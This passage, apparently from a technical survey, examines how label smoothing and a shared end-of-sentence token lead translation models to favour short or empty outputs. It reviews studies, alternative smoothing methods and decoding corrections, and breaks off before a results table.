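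Suppose beam search has found a translation with a log probability of −10. A first word with a log probability of −11 cannot lead to anything better, so the program skips every translation that begins with it. The program tries EOS first at each position, so it scores the empty translation first. If that score is −9, the threshold rises to −9 and the program skips even more translations.

Stahlberg and Byrne ran this search on a base-size Transformer that translates English into German, using 2,169 news sentences:

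| Search | BLEU | Output length / reference length | Most probable output missed | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam size 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

Beam search produced good translations largely because it failed to find the most probable output. Even with a beam size of 100, it missed that output for 53.6% of the sentences. The most probable translation was empty more often for long sentences, and almost always for those over 40 tokens.

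Ruling out very short outputs did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the most probable ones were still less than half as long as the source. When they required the same length as the beam search result, exact search reached the same BLEU score as beam search. The model's probabilities therefore ranked translations reasonably well only when the translations had the same length.

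Stahlberg and Byrne do not mention label smoothing, but they very probably used it. The standard settings for their Transformer include it, as Peters and Martins (2021) point out in *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*. Three other networks in the study also had many empty outputs: 47.7% for a recurrent network, 41.2% for a convolutional one and 25.8% for a larger Transformer. These networks came from an earlier competition entry. Stahlberg, de Gispert and Byrne (2018) state in *The University of Cambridge's Machine Translation Systems for WMT18* that they trained all the neural models in that entry with label smoothing. The study had no unsmoothed network for comparison, so we cannot tell from it how much smoothing contributed.

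### The same models with and without smoothing

Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) made that comparison in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*. They trained base-size Transformers with ε = 0 and ε = 0.1 on 4.5 million German-English and 19.2 million Japanese-Chinese sentence pairs. None of the training pairs had an empty translation. They then translated 200 test sentences in each direction with a beam size of 512, wide enough to find many empty outputs. The last two columns of the table give average log probabilities.

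| Direction | ε | Empty outputs | Output length / reference length | Empty translation | Reference translation, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 0 | 43.0% | 0.35 | −8.94 | −0.40 |
| German to English | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.26 | −9.41 | −0.51 |
| English to German | 0 | 42.5% | 0.36 | −9.47 | −0.38 |
| English to German | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.31 | −9.65 | −0.48 |
| Japanese to Chinese | 0 | 2.0% | 0.84 | −12.78 | −0.61 |
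| Japanese to Chinese | 0.1 | 3.0% | 0.77 | −11.78 | −0.72 |
| Chinese to Japanese | 0 | 0.5% | 0.89 | −12.95 | −0.47 |
| Chinese to Japanese | 0.1 | 1.0% | 0.78 | −11.97 | −0.57 |

Smoothing increased the share of empty outputs in all four directions. But each direction had only 200 sentences, so the rise from 43.0% to 52.5% amounts to 19 sentences, and the rise from 2% to 3% amounts to two. Shi and colleagues do not report repeated training runs.

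Smoothing raised the probability of the empty translation (EOS at the first position) only for Japanese and Chinese. It lowered that probability for German and English, yet these directions had by far the largest increase in empty outputs, so the correct translations must have lost even more probability.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a correct 20-word English translation of a German sentence. Without smoothing, its log probability is about 20 × −0.40 = −8.0, higher than the empty translation's −8.94. Smoothing lowers the correct translation's log probability by 2.2, to about 20 × −0.51 = −10.2, but lowers the empty translation's by only 0.47, to −9.41, so the empty translation becomes more probable.

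The loss per token, 0.10 to 0.11 in every translation direction, is close to −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105, the amount by which the smoothed optimum lowers a likely token's log-probability. This loss adds up over the tokens, so long translations lose the most. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, had already criticized smoothing for giving longer correct sentences lower target probabilities.

Dividing the score of the empty translation by the average score per token gives the length at which the empty translation and the reference have the same score. For German-to-English translation, this length falls from about 22 tokens without label smoothing to about 18 with it. The actual length varies by sentence, and beam search may find a translation with a higher probability than the reference.

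From Japanese to Chinese, smoothing lowered the score of a correct 20-token translation by 2.2 and raised the score of the empty one by 1.0. About two thirds of the change in the gap between them therefore still came from the correct translation.

Peters and Martins provide stronger evidence that smoothing has this effect. They trained translation models for six language directions, three times each, on between 200,000 and 610,000 sentence pairs. The table shows how often the empty translation was more probable than the output of beam search with a beam size of 5.

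| Direction | ε = 0 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 8.1% | 9.7% | 22.2% |
| English to German | 13.0% | 17.9% | 30.3% |
| Japanese to English | 23.1% | 23.0% | 34.8% |
| English to Japanese | 14.4% | 15.4% | 31.2% |
| Romanian to English | 9.1% | 12.2% | 54.0% |
| English to Romanian | 4.3% | 17.6% | 47.2% |

These percentages are upper limits on how often the empty translation was the most probable output, since some other output could have scored higher. With ε = 0.1, the share rose in every translation direction, though the two Romanian averages are uncertain, with standard deviations of nearly 15 points. The same ε always gave the best BLEU score among the values tried with the ordinary softmax. A developer who chose ε by BLEU would therefore have chosen the setting where the empty translation was most often overrated.

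Peters and Martins also replaced the softmax with entmax, which can give unlikely tokens a probability of exactly zero. Without smoothing, the empty translation outranked the beam search output in less than 1% of cases. With entmax and ε = 0.1, the share stayed below 1% for German and English but rose to 35% and 44% for the two Romanian directions.

*A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition* (Riley and Chiang, 2022), however, found that beam search outputs were essentially the same length whether or not models were trained with label smoothing. The models were trained on transcribed talks, including the German-English collection that Peters and Martins had used.

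The two findings may be compatible, because Peters and Martins compared probabilities while Riley and Chiang measured what the search returned. A narrow beam discards EOS at the first position if a few ordinary words are more likely there, so the empty translation can outscore the final output without the search returning it.

### Why EOS became less likely in one language pair

Shi and colleagues expected smoothing to raise the probability of every incorrect token, including EOS at the first position. No training sentence was empty, so the true probability of EOS there is zero and the smoothed optimum would be the floor, ε/V. With their vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, the logarithm of the floor is about −12.6. All four smoothed models gave EOS a probability above the floor, and the two for German and English gave it over 19 times the floor, so the models had evidently not learned that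 a translation cannot begin with EOS.

Smoothing should lower a token's probability when it is above 1/V and raise it when it is below. This may explain why the changes differ in sign, if we treat the unsmoothed model's probability as the network's best estimate of the true one. For a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, ln(1/V) is about −10.3. The unsmoothed log-probabilities for German (−8.94) and English (−9.47) were above this threshold and fell with smoothing, while those for Japanese (−12.78) and Chinese (−12.95) were below it and rose.

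The next table compares the measured values with those that the formula (1 − ε)p + ε/V gives when p is the unsmoothed probability:

| Direction | Unsmoothed | Formula, ε = 0.1 | Measured, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | −8.94 | −9.02 | −9.41 |
| English to German | −9.47 | −9.53 | −9.65 |
| Japanese to Chinese | −12.78 | −12.05 | −11.78 |
| Chinese to Japanese | −12.95 | −12.12 | −11.97 |

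This is only a rough check, and Shi and colleagues do not make it. It applies a formula for single probabilities to logarithms averaged over many sentences. The four translation directions come from just two language pairs, so the matching signs could be a coincidence. The sizes match less well, since the measured fall for German-to-English translation was about six times what the formula gives.

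The least likely token at the first position shows more clearly how far the networks were from the optimum. Without smoothing, its average log probability was between −27.5 and −23.5, depending on the translation direction. Smoothing raised this to between −18.7 and −17.5, making the token at least 300 times more likely. The token was still more than 100 times less likely than the floor, but the loss barely penalizes this shortfall.

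### One end-of-sentence token for every length

Label smoothing cannot be the main cause of empty translations, since 43% of the German-to-English outputs were empty without it. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the problem to ending every sentence, whatever its length, with the same EOS token.

The network computes the logit of EOS by multiplying an internal vector with a weight vector that is the same at all positions. Only the internal vector can change, so it must make the probability of EOS near 1 where a sentence should end and near 0 everywhere else. EOS is a very common target, because every training sentence contains it once. Shi and colleagues argue that the network therefore gives EOS some probability even at positions where no training sentence ended, including the first. They call this an implicit smoothing effect, and it does not depend on ε.

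If they are right, EOS should be likelier at the first position when the length of a translation is harder to predict. Shi and colleagues measured this difficulty by the perplexity of the target length given the source length. They then removed English-German training pairs with unusual lengths, keeping only the most frequent 75% or 50% of target lengths for each source length. None of the models in this table used label smoothing:

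| Training data | Perplexity of target length | Empty outputs | Log probability of EOS at first position |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, all lengths | 27.4 | 42.5% | −9.47 |
| English to German, 75% of lengths | 12.4 | 20.0% | −11.43 |
| English to German, 50% of lengths | 6.9 | 1.0% | −13.26 |
| Japanese to Chinese | 12.0 | 2.0% | −12.77 |

Making length more predictable almost eliminated empty outputs, a much larger effect than that of label smoothing. But unpredictable length explains only part of the problem. Japanese to Chinese had about the same perplexity as the 75% dataset but only a tenth as many empty outputs. The test sentences differed between the language pairs, and shorter sentences would produce fewer empty outputs. Removing training pairs with unusual lengths may also have removed faulty ones, such as translations that leave out half of the source.

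In a more direct test, Shi and colleagues gave each sentence length its own end token, adding 512 such tokens to the vocabulary. A sentence of seven tokens ended in EOS-7, and the decoder accepted EOS-7 only after exactly seven tokens. To produce an empty translation, a model would have to output the token for length zero, which never appeared as a target in training.

| Direction | Empty, one EOS | Empty, many EOS | Length ratio, one EOS | Length ratio, many EOS |
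|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 52.5% | 2.5% | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| English to German | 52.5% | 2.0% | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Japanese to Chinese | 3.0% | 0% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Chinese to Japanese | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The log probability of the end-of-sentence token at the first position fell from −9.41 to −30.7 for German-to-English translation. In every translation direction, the token was now almost as unlikely there as the least likely token in the vocabulary.

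All these models used ε = 0.1, but Shi and colleagues did not smooth the new end tokens, so the experiment changed both the end tokens and the smoothing. Removing smoothing alone cannot explain the result, because 43% of outputs were still empty in the German-to-English model trained without any smoothing. The separate end tokens must therefore account for most of the improvement.

The new tokens did not remove the general bias towards short outputs. The German-to-English translations were still 26% shorter than the references. Shi and colleagues do not report how the tokens affected translation quality at ordinary beam sizes.

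### A rare output can still be the most probable one

An empty translation with a log probability of −9.41 would appear about once in 12,000 random samples. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* confirms that empty translations are rare in unsmoothed models too. Depending on the language pair, between 2.8% and 33.3% of the test sentences had at least one empty translation among 1,000 samples, and those sentences averaged only about 1.2 empty translations each.

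The empty translation can still rank first because the rest of the probability is divided among an enormous number of other outputs. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that this can happen even in a perfectly trained model. Suppose a short sentence has 20 equally likely good translations, but a share of the training data instead contains one of ten bad outputs, chosen at random. A bad output becomes the most probable one only if that share exceeds a third. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ good outputs, as there might be for the abstract of a scientific paper, a share of about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ is enough. Exact search would then always return a bad output, even though sampling from the model would practically never produce one.

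Tasks with few correct answers should therefore be less affected. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, tested this with Transformers trained without label smoothing. At large beam sizes, quality dropped sharply for translation but levelled off for grammatical error correction, where most sentences have only a few good corrections. With beam sizes above 10, beam search always found the most probable correction. This correction had 40% of the probability on average, so an empty output was unlikely to be more probable.

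Yoshida and colleagues also applied exact search to larger language models. For LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The share was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned on instructions with full answers. For a Chinese-to-English translation model, the share was 57.7%. The translation model did use label smoothing, with ε = 0.1, according to *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis on fine-tuning and decoding.

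In the translation model, the probability of an empty output fell only moderately as source sentences grew longer. The probability of any particular full translation falls roughly exponentially with its length, so for long enough sentences the empty output becomes more probable. This fits Stahlberg and Byrne's finding that long sentences were the worst affected.

### Training a model not to stop early

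An empty translation is the extreme case of a translation that ends too soon. In *Characterizing and addressing the issue of oversmoothing in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, Kulikov, Eremeev and Cho (2021) measured the oversmoothing rate, which is how often a model assigns a higher probability to stopping at some point partway through a correct translation than to finishing it. The rate measures misplaced probability on the end-of-sentence token whether or not label smoothing caused it, despite the similar name.

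At each position t before the end of the reference, they check whether

p(EOS | x, w₁ … wₜ₋₁) > Πᵢ₌ₜ p(wᵢ | x, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

The product runs from position t to the end of the reference and includes the final EOS. The tokens before t appear in both the full and the shortened translation, so their probabilities cancel. The oversmoothing rate of a sentence is the share of positions at which the inequality holds.

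Suppose a reference has 20 words plus EOS, each of the 21 correct tokens has a probability of 0.6, and EOS has a probability of 0.001 at every earlier position. Stopping is more likely than finishing the sentence when at least 14 tokens remain, since 0.6¹⁴ is about 0.0008. This holds at the first 8 of the 20 positions, so the rate is 40%. If label smoothing multiplied all these probabilities by 0.9, stopping would be more likely when at least 12 tokens remained, and the rate would rise to 50%, even though EOS had become less likely at the wrong positions.

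Kulikov and colleagues found average rates from 34%, for a large German-to-English model, to 56%, for a Chinese-to-English model they trained on a small set of talks. They considered these rates far too high, although the ideal rate is above zero because some shortened sentences are acceptable translations.

To lower the rate, they added a penalty to the training loss. At each position of the reference, the penalty is

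max(0, ln p(EOS | x, w₁ … wₜ₋₁) − Σᵢ₌ₜ ln p(wᵢ | x, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) + m)

The penalty is zero at a given position if the log probability of the rest of the correct sentence exceeds that of EOS by at least m, which Kulikov and colleagues set to 0.0001 in their experiments. Otherwise, training lowers the probability of EOS at that position and raises the probabilities of the remaining correct tokens. Because this puts extra weight on the later parts of sentences, they first trained each model with the ordinary loss and added the penalty only during fine-tuning.

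At the strongest setting, the rate fell from 34% to 3% for the German-to-English model and from 56% to 17% for the Chinese-to-English one. The initial training used label smoothing with ε = 0.1, which Kulikov and colleagues switched off when they introduced the penalty. This may have contributed to the improvement, but it cannot explain all of it, because the rate kept falling as they strengthened the penalty with smoothing already off.

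Perplexity on the reference translations hardly changed. Models that predict correct tokens about equally well can therefore assign very different probabilities to stopping early, and training with the ordinary loss does little to favor one over another.

With a strong penalty, translation length stayed almost constant as the beam grew, and wide beams lost less quality than before. Wide beams still produced worse translations than narrow ones, and the penalty did not improve BLEU at the small beam sizes common in practice.

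## 2017 to 2021: choosing which wrong tokens receive the probability

Uniform smoothing gives every wrong token the same target probability, so at the start of a translation, EOS gets as much as a synonym of the right word. Between 2017 and 2021, several groups tried to distribute the probability more sensibly. Most of their methods improved on uniform smoothing by about half a BLEU point or less, and some should make EOS more likely where it is wrong.

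### Word frequencies and EOS

The simplest alternative replaces the uniform distribution with each token's frequency uₖ in the training data, as in the unigram smoothing that speech researchers used in 2016. The optimum becomes (1 − ε)q + εu. Compared with uniform smoothing, rare words gain less probability and common words gain more, whether or not they fit the context.

EOS occurs once in every training sentence, so if sentences average 25 tokens including EOS, its frequency is 0.04. With ε = 0.1, unigram smoothing then gives EOS a minimum probability of 0.004 at the optimum, compared with 0.000003 under uniform smoothing over 32,000 tokens. Unigram smoothing raises this minimum whenever the average sentence has fewer tokens than the vocabulary, which is always the case in translation. It lowered the minimum for the speech recognizers of 2016 because they had only 31 output tokens and much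 longer transcripts.

### Rewarding entropy

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, tested the penalty on low-entropy predictions that Szegedy and colleagues had mentioned but not tried. Their confidence penalty subtracts a multiple of the prediction's entropy from the ordinary loss:

loss = −ln p(label) − βH(p)

Since H(p) = ln K − KL(p‖u) for uniform u, this amounts to adding βKL(p‖u). Label smoothing adds a multiple of KL(u‖p), the same divergence with the arguments reversed. KL(u‖p) weights all classes equally, so a single very unlikely class can make it large, whereas KL(p‖u) weights each class by its predicted probability, so very unlikely classes contribute little.

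Per unit of weight, a gradient descent step on the uniform part of the smoothed loss changes logit k by 1/K − pₖ, while a step on the entropy term changes it by pₖ(−ln pₖ − H(p)). Pereyra and colleagues imagine a network that gives "Audi" a probability of 10⁻³ and "carrot" 10⁻⁹ for an image of a BMW. If there are 1,000 classes and "BMW" has nearly all the remaining probability, the uniform part does not change the logit of "Audi" and raises that of "carrot" by 0.001. The entropy term raises the logit of "Audi" by 0.007 and that of "carrot" by 2 × 10⁻⁸.

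They compared the methods on several tasks. Lower is better in every row except BLEU.

| Task | Neither | Uniform | Unigram | Confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 74.7 |
| English to German, BLEU | 23.41 | 23.52 | 23.57 | 23.4 |
| Wall Street Journal, word error rate | 14.2 | 11.3 | 11.0 | 12.7 |

Unigram smoothing was never clearly better than uniform smoothing. Its advantage in speech recognition was smaller than the standard deviation across its own runs (0.35). In that task, it also had the practical benefit of giving no probability to tokens that never occur as labels, such as the start token. With uniform smoothing and the confidence penalty, the researchers had to mask these tokens. The confidence penalty helped most in language modelling, did worse in speech recognition and made no difference to translation once the model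 also used dropout.

### Why only label smoothing rules out zeros

Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, placed both methods in one family, with a parameter α between 0 and 1:

J(u, p) = [H((1 − α)u + αp) − (1 − α)H(u) − αH(p)] / (α(1 − α))

As α approaches 0, this becomes the confidence penalty, KL(p‖u), and as α approaches 1, it becomes label smoothing, KL(u‖p). For any α below 1, the penalty stays finite even if some tokens have zero probability, because every entropy in the formula lies between 0 and ln V. Under label smoothing, a single token with zero probability makes the penalty infinite. Meister and colleagues consider this a flaw, since a language model should be able to learn that some words cannot occur.

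But a finite cost does not make zero the best value. For every α below 1, the cost falls infinitely steeply as a token's probability rises from zero, so the optimum still gives every token something. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Label Smoothing in Neural Machine Translation*, solved the case of the confidence penalty and found that it raises every wrong token. If only one continuation is possible, the correct token has probability p and each wrong one r, where

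p/r = exp(1/(βp))

All the wrong tokens are equally probable, as under uniform smoothing. With 10,000 tokens, their combined probability rises from 0.00002 at β = 0.05 to 0.11 at β = 0.1.

Trained models differed only slightly in how often they assigned near-zero probabilities. At the same average entropy, models trained with the confidence penalty gave 0.7% of words a probability below e⁻¹⁵ (about 0.0000003), while those trained with label smoothing gave practically none a probability that low. A softmax model cannot output an exact zero, whichever loss function it is trained with.

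Meister and colleagues tuned the strength of each method. The table gives BLEU scores for Transformers translating into English, with their smoothing weights converted to ε.

| Source language | None | Uniform, ε = 0.1 | Uniform, tuned | Confidence penalty, tuned | Whole family, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, news | 31.1 | 31.3 | 31.7 (ε = 0.26) | 31.6 | 32.0 |
| German, talks | 35.7 | 36.9 | 37.2 (ε = 0.33) | 37.5 | 37.5 |
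| Japanese, talks | 13.8 | 15.2 | 16.2 (ε = 0.49) | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Raising the smoothing strength ε above the usual 0.1 improved BLEU by 0.3 to 1.0 points. Then changing the type of penalty, which α controls, added at most 0.3 points and lowered BLEU by the same amount on Japanese. BLEU depended much more on a model's average entropy than on α, which supports the claim that label smoothing is not special. α still had a small effect, and methods close to label smoothing were harder to tune because they worked well over a narrower range of strengths.

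### The entropy bonus in large language models

Developers also add the entropy term as a bonus in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The bonus is meant to keep the model trying different answers. Recent work on large language models shows how it affects implausible tokens when the output comes from sampling instead of beam search.

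*Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a plain entropy bonus made the distribution over tokens nearly uniform and moved many meaningless tokens up the ranking. In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the harm grows with the length of the answer. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, a mild bonus helped when answers were limited to 512 tokens, but every bonus they tried worsened results at limits of 4,096 tokens or more. On an arithmetic puzzle, the strongest bonus cut accuracy from 64% to almost zero.

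They attribute this to the growing risk of sampling at least one invalid token as answers get longer. If the risk is 0.1% per step, 60% of 512-token answers contain no invalid tokens, compared with only 2% of 4,096-token answers. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) adds that clipping large gradients does not help, because it limits the size of an update without changing its direction.

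Huang and colleagues computed the entropy only over plausible tokens, such as the smallest set with 99% of the probability, and this worked better than the ordinary entropy bonus. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) proposes a similar restriction. Neither method rewards the model for making EOS more likely when EOS is outside the plausible set.

### Which positions, how much and towards what

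For translation, Gao and colleagues varied which positions in the training sentences to smooth, the smoothing weight ε, and the distribution r, which can be any distribution. At the chosen positions, they replaced the hard target t with (1 − ε)t + εr. They kept hard targets elsewhere.

Smoothing more positions generally gave better translations, and choosing the positions where r was most uncertain worked no better than choosing at random. A smoothing strength of ε = 0.1 was enough to raise BLEU, which stayed high between 0.3 and 0.6. BLEU collapsed only as ε approached 1, where the targets no longer depend on the training sentences.

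For r, they tried uniform and unigram distributions, a language model and a second translation model. The two models use context, so they should favour plausible words. Both lowered perplexity on validation data, but neither gave better translations than the simple distributions. A language model helped more only when the researchers deliberately trained it on the test data. *Unifying Input and Output Smoothing in Neural Machine Translation* (Gao, Liao and Ney, 2020) also concludes that simple distributions are good enough.

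A language model should give EOS almost no probability at the first position, because its training sentences are never empty. But later in the sentence, it gives EOS more probability wherever the text so far looks complete, even if much of the source is untranslated. This may be one reason quality fell quickly with wider beams when r came from a language model, although Gao and colleagues do not report output lengths.

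Their best recipe applied unigram smoothing to every position with ε = 0.3. It beat uniform smoothing with ε = 0.1 in all seven language pairs, by 0.4 to 0.7 BLEU points. But the recipe changes both the distribution and ε, and most of the improvement probably came from the larger ε. Pereyra and colleagues found a difference of only 0.05 between the two distributions at equal strength, while Meister and colleagues gained 0.3 to 1.0 by raising ε alone.

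This small gain comes with a higher probability of EOS where it is wrong. The next table shows the optimum for a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, assuming that only one continuation is possible at each step and that EOS makes up 4% of the training tokens. The last column gives the length, including EOS, at which a correct translation becomes less likely than an empty one.

| Method | Correct token | EOS at first position | Length at which empty wins |
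|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, ε = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.00001 | 110 tokens |
| Uniform, ε = 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.00003 | 26 tokens |
| Unigram, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.012 | 13 tokens |
| Confidence penalty, β = 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.00008 | 6 tokens |

The second and fourth rows use the settings that Meister and colleagues found best for German talks. The optima in these rows have 40% and 88% of the maximum possible entropy, and the trained models came close, with 40% and 81%. The decoder kept only five partial outputs and divided each score by length, which prevented a drop in BLEU. Gao and colleagues also saw no fall in quality for unigram smoothing with beam sizes up to 10. Neither group measured how often the empty translation was the most probable.

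### Similar words and related sentences

Li et al. (2020), in *Data-Dependent Gaussian Prior Objective for Language Generation*, ranked the wrong tokens by their similarity in meaning to the right one, and Saha, Das and Srihari (2021), in *Similarity Based Label Smoothing For Dialogue Generation*, used similar weights for chat systems. Both groups report better results than their baselines. Translation systems often share a vocabulary between the two languages, so uniform smoothing gives probability to implausible words from the source language. Chen, Xu and Chang (2022), in *Focus on the Target's Vocabulary*, set the smoothed probability of these words to zero, with consistent gains in quality and calibration. EOS belongs to the target vocabulary, so it still receives smoothed probability, and its share doubles if the same ε goes to half as many tokens.

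A similar word can still be wrong in its sentence. Lukasik, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Label Smoothing for Sequence to Sequence Problems*, therefore smoothed towards whole sentences:

loss = −ln p(y | x) − (ε/n) Σ ln p(y′ | x)

Here y is the reference translation and the sum runs over n related sentences y′. To find them, the researchers turned every target sentence in the training data into a vector with BERT, a pre-trained language model. They took the 100 nearest neighbours of y and kept the five that shared the most words and phrases with it. For "Yesterday, he scored a 94 on his final", the first related sentence was "He had 94 points in the final test yesterday". The second was about a child's score on a medical test, so the method also rewards some fluent but wrong translations.

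| Method | English to German | English to Czech | English to French |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 28.03 | 21.19 | 39.66 |
| Uniform, ε = 0.1 | 28.72 | 21.47 | 39.87 |
| Related sentences, ε = 0.1 | 29.99 | 22.82 | 39.84 |
| Related sentences, ε = 0.01 | 29.51 | 22.30 | 40.82 |

The gain over uniform smoothing was 0.95 to 1.35 BLEU points with the better ε for each language, the largest gain of any method here. It was 0.8 to 0.95 points with ε fixed at 0.01. Lukasik and colleagues found the gains statistically significant, but their test resampled the test sentences and did not measure variation between training runs. The improvement disappeared without the filter for shared words and phrases, and training time grows with the number of related sentences.

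The extra loss does not give any implausible token its own target, because every y′ is a real sentence. No y′ is empty, so EOS is never a target at the first position. The loss can favor a shorter sentence, but only a complete one. The model may still give EOS some probability at the first position, as unsmoothed models do when sentences of all lengths share one end token. Lukasik and colleagues did not measure this probability.

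### Outputs that can be exactly zero

The version of entmax that Peters and Martins mainly used in place of softmax computes

pₖ = max(0, 1 + (zₖ − τ)/2)²

and chooses τ so that the probabilities sum to one. Any token whose logit is at least 2 below τ gets exactly zero. For the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" from the first example, entmax gives 0.581, 0.374, 0.045 and 0, where softmax gave 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A token whose logit leads all others by 2 gets probability 1, so a network can match a hard target with finite logits.

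Zeros would make the ordinary smoothed loss infinite, so Peters and Martins put the smoothed target into the loss that belongs to entmax, whose gradient is again the prediction minus the target. They also showed that, apart from a constant, smoothing adds the same term to either loss:

ε(z(label) − average logit)

The optimum is still the smoothed target, which gives every token a probability of at least ε/V, so a model that reached it would have none of the zeros that entmax makes possible. In practice, most of the zeros remain because a tiny error in a wrong token's logit is enough to produce one. With ε = 0.1 and 32,000 tokens, a wrong token at its target probability has a logit only 0.0035 above the point where entmax sets its probability to zero.

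The table gives the ranges over six translation directions. The last column shows how often the empty translation was more probable than the result of beam search.

| ε with entmax | Share of vocabulary above zero | Empty translation more probable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07% to 0.12% | 0.03% to 0.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.14% to 0.21% | 0.9% to 6.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.8% to 8.7% | 0.7% to 44% |

Whether a model keeps the end-of-sequence (EOS) token matters more than how many tokens it keeps. With ε = 0.1, the German-to-English models kept the most tokens but rarely gave too much probability to the empty translation, while the English-to-Romanian models kept the fewest and did so most often. For Japanese, the result varied greatly between training runs.

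Without smoothing, entmax scored 0.2 to 0.6 BLEU points higher than smoothed softmax in five translation directions and 0.2 lower in the sixth. Adding smoothing to entmax changed its score by at most about 0.3 points either way. The BLEU gain is modest, but entmax models with little or no smoothing overrate the empty translation far less often than smoothed softmax models do. The best ε for entmax was 0.01 in five of the six directions, so tuning for BLEU usually selects a setting that is fairly safe from this error. However, ε = 0.1 gave lower calibration error in every direction.

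## 2022: the bias towards short outputs and how to remove it

Entmax and the alternative smoothing distributions require training a new model. Liang and colleagues sought a remedy for translation models already trained with ordinary smoothing. They calculated how strongly smoothing favours short translations, then corrected the probabilities during decoding.

### A penalty on every token

Their argument starts from the smoothed optimum, p* = (1 − ε)q + ε/V. Beam search mostly compares likely tokens, for which ε/V is negligible, so ln p* is about ln q + ln(1 − ε). Over an output of n tokens, this adds up to

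ln p*(w₁ … wₙ | x) ≈ ln q(w₁ … wₙ | x) + n ln(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.1, smoothing therefore lowers an output's score by about 0.105 per token, close to the 0.10 to 0.11 that Shi and colleagues measured. The penalty is smaller for unlikely tokens. The exact change is ln(1 − ε + ε/(Vq)), which for V = 32,000 is −0.105 at q = 0.01 and −0.071 at q = 0.0001. It reaches zero at q = 1/V.

The penalty hardly affects the ranking of outputs of the same length, but it can reverse the ranking of outputs of different lengths. Suppose a 20-token translation has a true probability of 0.02 and a 15-token translation that leaves out a phrase has 0.015. Multiplying by 0.9 for each token gives 0.0024 for the full translation and 0.0031 for the shorter one, which now ranks first.

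### An upper limit on length

At the smoothed optimum, an output of n tokens, including EOS, has a probability of at most (1 − ε + ε/V)ⁿ, while the empty output has at least ε/V. The empty output must therefore win whenever

n > ln(ε/V) / ln(1 − ε + ε/V)

For ε = 0.1 and V = 32,000, the right-hand side is −12.68 / −0.1054, or 120.3. Any output of 121 tokens or more then scores below the empty one, however long the source text is. The limit depends strongly on ε:

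| ε | Length at which the empty output must win, V = 32,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,491 tokens |
| 0.1 | 121 tokens |
| 0.2 | 54 tokens |
| 0.3 | 33 tokens |

Vocabulary size matters much less. At ε = 0.1, quadrupling the vocabulary adds only about 13 tokens.

These limits are higher than they would be in practice, because they assume that every token of the long output is certain. In the unsmoothed German-to-English model that Shi and colleagues trained, the tokens of the reference translations had a typical probability of about 0.67. If each token's true probability were 0.67, the smoothed optimum would give the empty output a higher probability than a translation of 26 or more tokens. Without smoothing, a model that matched the true distribution would never rank the empty output higher, because the true probability of an empty translation is zero.

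A trained model could allow outputs longer than the limit if it gave a correct token a probability above 0.9 or gave EOS a probability below the floor. The limit can also be lower than calculated. The smoothed German-to-English model gave EOS a probability far above the floor at the first position, which would lower the limit from 121 tokens to about 90.

The limit also applies only if the decoder ranks outputs by total probability and finds the best one. At a perfect optimum, EOS at the first position would be tied with every other impossible token, so only a beam almost as large as the vocabulary would be sure to keep it. In trained models it ranks higher. In one example from *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018), the empty translation ranked 622nd at the first step. By the third step it had a better score than the correct translation, but a narrow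 beam would already have discarded it. A smoothed model with a beam size of 4 can therefore still produce long outputs.

### Subtracting the floor

Solving the formula for the optimum for q gives the true distribution:

q = (p* − ε/V) / (1 − ε)

In a trained model, some tokens fall below ε/V, and this formula would make their probabilities negative. Liang and colleagues therefore set negative values to zero and rescale the rest to sum to one:

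p′ₖ = max(0, pₖ − δ) / Σⱼ max(0, pⱼ − δ)

The theoretical value of δ is the floor, ε/V. In the earlier example with tokens A, B and C and a vocabulary of 32,000, subtracting the floor leaves 0.63, 0.18, 0.09 and zeros, and rescaling restores the true values of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The correction thus removes the penalty on likely tokens and sets the probability of impossible ones, including a premature EOS, to zero.

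Greedy decoding gives the same output with or without the correction. At each step, the decoder subtracts the same number from every token's probability and divides by the same total, so the most probable token stays the same. Beam search compares products of probabilities over several steps, so the correction can change its output. In the example with two translations, the correction divides by 0.9 twenty times for the full translation and fifteen times for the shorter one, which ranks the full translation first again.

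### Results with narrow and wide beams

Liang and colleagues trained base-size Transformers to translate from English into four languages, using either label smoothing (ε = 0.1) or hard targets. Each table cell gives the BLEU score with a beam size of 4, then 200.

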